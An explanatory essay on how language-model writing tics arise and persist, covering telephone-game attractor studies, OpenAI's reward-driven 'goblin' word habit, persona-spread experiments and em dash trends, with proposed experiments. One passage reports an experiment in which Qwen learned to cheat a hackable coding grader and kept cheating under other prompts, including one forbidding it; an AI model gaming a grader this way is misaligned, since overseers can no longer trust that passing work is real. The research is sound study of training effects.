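Experiments modelled on the children's game of telephone can show whether rewriting itself pulls text towards particular features. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 20 varied human-written texts. Depending on the instructions, a model rephrased the text, took inspiration from it or continued it, then passed the result to a fresh copy of itself, for 50 steps. The study measured toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

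To find an attractor, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the starting and final values of each property:

final value = *I* + *k* · starting value.

If *k* is between −1 and 1, repeating the whole chain brings the value closer to *I*/(1 − *k*), which they call the attractor's position. They define its strength as 1 − *k*. For positive *k*, a strength near 1 means that the starting text hardly matters. In an invented example, texts that start with no em dashes per 1,000 words end up with two, and texts that start with ten end up with four. Then *I* is 2 and *k* is 0.2, which puts the attractor at 2.5 dashes per 1,000 words, with a strength of 0.8.

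Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. Toxicity had the strongest, quickly falling to almost zero. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so a model's own tendencies show most when the task constrains it least. The position of the attractor differed between models. For example, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini made them longer.

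The definition is broad, and random error in measuring the starting texts also makes *k* smaller, which looks like weak attraction even where there is none. A single straight line fits some cases badly, such as the two Llama models, where positivity settled around two separate values. The rapid fall in toxicity is much less likely to be an artefact.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a text 15 times in succession. The wording soon began to alternate between two versions. In one chain, a rule "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8 and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9. The researchers measured this with

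1 − average distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier,

where the distance runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones. GPT-4o mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60.

The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues varied the prompts, raised the randomness or switched between four models from three companies. The paraphrases also became more predictable to Llama 3 8B even when other models had written them, which suggests that the models share some preferences. At each step, the researchers generated ten paraphrases and passed on the most probable one. This probably strengthened the cycle, since picking one at random weakened it.

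These cycles are attractors in the mathematical sense, but they don't show that different texts become more alike, because each comparison is between versions of the same text. A text with many dashes and a text with none could each settle into its own cycle and stay as different as they were.

Studies of a single round of rewriting measure changes that are closer to familiar tics. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise 86 student essays from 2021. On a computed map of meaning, all three moved the essays in the same direction, into an area that no human essay had occupied. The shifts were large even when the models were asked for minimal edits. But all the essays discussed self-driving cars, and the map reflects content as well as style. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured style directly and found that personal stories rewritten by models had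 longer words, more elaborate punctuation, and fewer contractions and first-person pronouns.

Rewriting can push every text in the same direction without making the texts converge. If it added two dashes to each one, the average would rise but the texts would remain just as far apart, and further rounds might keep adding more. Convergence requires texts with few dashes to gain them and texts with very many to lose some. Neither Perez and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report counts of em dashes, "delve" or "not X, but Y", so it's unknown whether any of these has an attractor. Counting them in saved chains would be easy, and Perez and colleagues have published theirs.

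Even a positive result would not be a full explanation. The models in these chains kept the same weights throughout, and nearly all of them had already been trained as assistants. Their tendencies could come from preference training, and the chains would then reveal a bias created by selection during that training. In two model families, Perez and colleagues found that assistants and their base models had different attractors for length and difficulty, so post-training does shift these attractors.

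A chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output, is closer to a series of model releases. Perez and colleagues cite several experiments with such chains, in which the most likely outputs sometimes took over and rare ones disappeared. A tic that is already common could therefore spread even if training did not reward it, while a rare one would vanish.

### Inertia or attraction

Distillation shows that a new model can pick up a habit by copying an earlier model's text, and that the habit can survive later training with no sign that it is rewarded. The habit then persists through inertia, unless the copying itself is biased towards it. If it is, models trained on examples with very different rates of a tic would end up with similar rates.

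Distillation also makes it harder to find models that are really unrelated. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without Grok's answers and then tested it on them, and it assigned 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. The classifier had to choose one of the models it was trained on, so this doesn't prove that Grok learned from ChatGPT. But if Grok, Claude and DeepSeek share a tic, each may have developed it independently, or some may have learned it from ChatGPT's text, and counting the tic in their answers can't show which.

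A cleaner test would start with several base models whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT. Researchers could fine-tune each one on the same human-written answers, edited to contain no em dashes, a moderate number or a great many, and then train a series of successors from each, using the previous model's unfiltered output. If each series kept roughly its starting rate, that would mean models inherit their use of dashes from earlier models' text. If all the series drifted towards the same rate, the training process itself would be pushing models towards that rate.

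## A reward introduced and withdrawn: creature words in OpenAI's models

OpenAI came close to running such an experiment by accident. Its models began calling small nuisances "goblins" and "gremlins". Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes users who had been told, for example, that ovens are "filthy little goblins". OpenAI traced the habit to one reward, withdrew it and published some of the figures.

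### From one personality to the rest of ChatGPT

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, OpenAI found that "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. OpenAI didn't report how often either word appeared, so both may still have been rare.

GPT-5.1 probably didn't start the habit. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blog, reports that "gremlin" appeared in its writer's old ChatGPT conversations in November 2024, in an answer from GPT-4o. "Goblin" first appeared in March 2025, probably from the same model. One person's chats can't show how common the words were, but they do show that OpenAI's models were already producing them, which matters because a reward can only reinforce words a model already produces.

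The first clue to the cause came with GPT-5.4, when the words became more common again. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" option had a system prompt with instructions to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses mentioned the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

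The prompt alone might have explained this, so OpenAI also examined its rewards. It used its coding tool, Codex, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the rollouts with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. If the words had no effect on the reward, we would expect this in about half the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were, or whether people or a model produced them. Mother Jones attributes them to human evaluators.

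This comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the words themselves, because answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was for playfulness. OpenAI's account describes unknowingly giving high rewards to creature metaphors, which would be a direct reward, but elsewhere it describes rewarding a playful style in which the words happened to occur, which would be linkage. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same answers and scoring them again would have shown whether the word itself raised the reward.

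The reward applied only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without it. The absolute increases could still be very different. Suppose the share of answers mentioning a goblin rose from 2% to 8% with the prompt and from 0.025% to 0.1% without it. Both shares would have quadrupled, but the first would have risen by 6 percentage points and the second by only 0.075.

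Both kinds of answer come from the same weights, so training on one can directly change the other. The words could spread further through OpenAI's feedback loop, in which rewarded rollouts become examples for supervised fine-tuning. Rewards select for the words at first, but once developers fine-tune a model on those rollouts, it can keep using the words by copying the examples, even if nothing rewards them anymore.

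OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as well as "goblin" and "gremlin". Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter that removed every creature word would also have removed ordinary text about frogs.

### Goblins in small models

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced part of this case. They had a language model include the word "Goblin" in every answer to a varied set of requests, then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on the answers. They trained each copy with one of 15 system prompts and tested it with the others.

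How far the habit spread depended on the training prompt. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and 50.5% with other prompts. After training with a "playful mentor" prompt, the gap between the two rates was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt.

Zhao and colleagues think that a model's default persona influences its answers even when a prompt asks for a different persona, so training that changes the default also affects answers under other prompts. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state with no system prompt. Behaviours learned with more distant prompts tended to spread less. The correlation between distance and confinement averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama across four behaviours, including mentioning goblins.

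The apparent conflict between the playful-mentor result and OpenAI's may come from their different measures. Zhao and colleagues measured a difference in percentage points, while OpenAI compared proportional increases. In percentage points, the increase in OpenAI's models' use of "goblin" may also have been mostly confined to the Nerdy personality. The small increase in the other personalities was noticeable because they produced 97.5% of ChatGPT's responses.

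Earlier training can also make a later habit spread more widely. When the researchers began by training the playful-mentor version to answer as the model does with no system prompt, the goblin gap shrank from 61.9 points to 51.3. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, so a habit rewarded under one personality might spread beyond it more easily than in a single short experiment.

These goblins came from imitation, whereas OpenAI's came from a reward. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on coding problems with a grader that could be cheated. Qwen learned to cheat under one system prompt, then cheated in 42% to 55% of answers under each of the four prompts tested, including one that forbade it. They did not fine-tune the model on old rollouts, so a reward alone can spread a behaviour from one prompt to others.

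The researchers could also keep the goblins in one place. They trained the model to minimise

loss on the goblin answers + KL(original model ‖ new model),

where the KL term measures how far the new model's answers without a system prompt have moved from the original's. With this addition, Llama still mentioned goblins in 64.0% of answers under the training prompt, but in only 6.1% under the others. A company could use the same method to give one personality an odd vocabulary without passing it on to everyone else.

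### Keeping the dates apart

A natural experiment is a change made for practical reasons that researchers can study as if they had made it themselves. It works best when only one thing changes, but OpenAI made several changes to deal with the creature words, and they took effect at different times.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What this could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March 2026 | Retired the Nerdy personality | Answers to users who had chosen it |
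| By late April 2026 | Removed the reward and filtered creature words from training data | Models trained afterwards |
| Late April 2026 | Released GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause | Users of the new model |
| 9 July 2026 | Released GPT-5.6 to the public | Users of the new model |

Creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 after mid-March. OpenAI attributes the fall to the retirement of Nerdy, which removed a prompt but didn't change the model's weights. Based on the earlier figures, mentions of "goblin" would have fallen by about two-thirds if every Nerdy user had received ordinary answers instead. GPT-5.4 would presumably have started using creature words more often again if someone had restored the old prompt. The fall therefore can't show whether the habit would have lasted without a reward.

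GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when compared only with GPT-5.4's answers without that personality. This time the model's weights had changed. The reward may still have been active during part of GPT-5.5's training, which would be a case of selection. The model also learned from examples that often mentioned goblins, which would be a case of inertia.

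Copying can make a habit more common, even without a reward, if the examples come from a different setting. Suppose 8% of Nerdy rollouts and 0.1% of ordinary ones contain the word "goblin", and developers build a fine-tuning set in which 5% of the examples are Nerdy rollouts with the prompt removed and the rest are ordinary. About 0.5% of the examples then contain the word, five times the ordinary rate. A model that imitated them perfectly would use it in ordinary answers more often than its predecessor did. OpenAI hasn't said whether it mixed rollouts in this way.

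Counts from ChatGPT also depend on what people ask. Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, offers a partial check because its users ask different questions. Arena plotted creature words in successive GPT models and confirmed the increase, as quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from April 2026. It had not instructed GPT-5.5 to avoid creatures.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* did not find the goblin habit. It asked GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 ten times each what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and none of them mentioned a goblin. The paper took this as evidence against an artefact of preference training. But a word that appears in one answer in 200 would be absent from all ten answers 95% of the time. A more direct test was no better at detecting the habit. When asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin"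 eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did, although GPT-5.5 was the model people were complaining about.

### GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models

ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins for a while after OpenAI explained the habit. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026), published in early May, gives examples from one long conversation about a presentation, including a file-format goblin in a necktie. We would expect this, because removing a reward and filtering data can only help models trained later, and the instruction against creatures was in the prompt for Codex.

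OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced the general release of the next model family, GPT-5.6, ten weeks after the company had published the cause, so both corrections could have applied to at least part of its training. There seems to be no public count of creature words in GPT-5.6 or the GPT-6 models, but indirect evidence suggests that the problem faded. Graphite describes the overuse of "goblins" as occurring from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. The list of phrases that OpenAI suggests developers forbid in GPT-6 still includes "delve" but names no creatures.

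Graphite has published the articles it collected from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so anyone could search them for the word "goblin". Chat replies would be a better place to look, because OpenAI's models used creature words in jokes and asides that a web article might not contain. Arena could extend its plot to these two models.

Even if the later models used no creature words, it would remain uncertain why the words survived into GPT-5.5. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the training data for those later models, and either change could have been enough to eliminate the words. The evidence that selection made the words common is still stronger than for any other tic, because OpenAI found a reward that favoured them and saw them increase while training with it.

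### Em dashes at OpenAI and Writer

OpenAI's em dash rate fell from 10.62 per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1 to 1.43 in GPT-5.4, which also seems to favour selection. Altman has said that the company added dashes because users liked them and then ended up with too many. If OpenAI withdrew whatever had favoured them, the decline matches the table of predictions.

But GPT-5.4's low rate of em dashes could also mean that the habit came back and a penalty is holding it down. The two explanations would lead to different results if OpenAI stopped discouraging em dashes, but nothing suggests that it has. The instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, which TidBITS quotes from Ars Technica, still told the model not to use them unless asked. That line may be a precaution, or GPT-5.5 may still have had some tendency to use em dashes.

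An 87% fall is harder to explain by inertia alone, because a habit should continue at the same rate if nobody does anything about it. Inertia could still explain why dashes were common before the fall, if GPT-4.1 learned them from old example answers that OpenAI later replaced.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 are hard to compare mainly because they differ in more than one way. Several releases came between them, and only GPT-5.4 can reason before it answers. The pretraining text, example answers and graders may also have changed. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 make a closer comparison because they are consecutive releases. Franzen reports that dashes fell 99% from one to the other while most of the model's other tells remained, so Anthropic probably targeted dashes. Whether it changed the example answers, the reward or both is unknown.

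Writer's models gained the habit rather than losing it. Chambers found no em dashes in Palmyra X4 and about 22 per 1,000 words in X5. Each model gave five answers of about 100 words, so X5 must have written around 11 dashes. If X4 had shared that rate, a count of zero would be extremely unlikely, so the difference is real, at least for short conversational paragraphs. But X4 may still use some em dashes, because even at a true rate of six per 1,000 words, it would produce none in a sample this size about 5% of the time.

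X4 didn't have the dash habit, so X5 can't have inherited it from X4. X5 could have learned it from another company's model, if Writer used that model's answers as training examples, or from new pretraining text. It could also have come from raters who preferred dashes or a reward model that scored them higher. Chambers suggests a new dataset, a different feedback method or different instructions to raters, but says he doesn't know which it was. The change therefore doesn't favour any of the explanations.

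Many habits change with every release. Graphite found that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra shared fewer than half of their combined tells, and OpenAI probably didn't target every tell that differed. Researchers who search thousands of phrases for one that vanished will find many, including some that disappeared as a side effect of other changes. A natural experiment is more convincing when someone predicts, before the new model comes out, which habit will change.

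### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could recreate the goblin case in an open model such as OLMo 3, whose data and training stages are public. They would first train it with a Nerdy-style prompt and a reward that favours creature words, and save its rollouts. They would then train four successors from the original base model on those rollouts, but for two of them they would first replace the creature words with plain equivalents.

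| | Rollouts left as they are | Creature words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward kept** | Reward and copying | Reward only |
| **Reward removed** | Copying only | Neither |

GPT-5.5 probably belongs in the top left cell, and later OpenAI models belong in the bottom right if OpenAI applied both corrections to them. These models differ in both the reward and the data, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. Models in the other two cells would show the effect of each correction alone. If creature words were common even in the bottom right cell, they would be coming from pretraining or some other part of the training process.

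For an older tic, the researchers would start with one that the open model's assistant clearly overuses, and make a separate version of the model without each possible source:

- **Pretraining text.** Replace the tic with ordinary alternatives in the corpus and train from scratch. This is the most expensive change, so the model would have to be small.
- **Example answers.** Edit the tic out of the supervised fine-tuning data and change nothing else.
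- **Preference judgements.** Adjust the reward model until it gives the same score to two versions of an answer that differ only in the tic.
- **Earlier models' text.** Use only human-written examples, edited to contain the tic as often as the original examples did. Otherwise this change would also remove the tic from the examples.

If the example answers and the reward could each sustain a tic alone, removing either one would make little difference, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that neither matters. They would therefore also need to test a version with every source removed, then add the sources back one by one.

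Each version should then run for several generations, because an unrewarded tic may fade slowly, as in the worked example. Every new model would start from its version's base model and learn from its predecessor's answers, except in the version without model-written text, where each generation would use the human examples again. Each version would also need several independent training runs, because counting more answers from a single run can't show how much the result depends on chance in training.

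The researchers would count the tic and its likely substitutes, such as double hyphens in place of em dashes, in answers to a fixed set of prompts with no system prompt.

In the final stage, the researchers would restore the original reward model in the versions that had been given a neutral one. If the tic had declined under the neutral model and then became common again, the reward had been sustaining it. In another group, they would keep the reward model neutral but penalise the tic for several generations, then lift the penalty. Whether the tic then increased again or stayed rare would distinguish attraction from inertia, as in the table of predictions.

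An open model might not behave like ChatGPT, but OpenAI could run the four-way comparison itself, since it has presumably kept the Nerdy reward, the unfiltered examples and the base model behind GPT-5.5.
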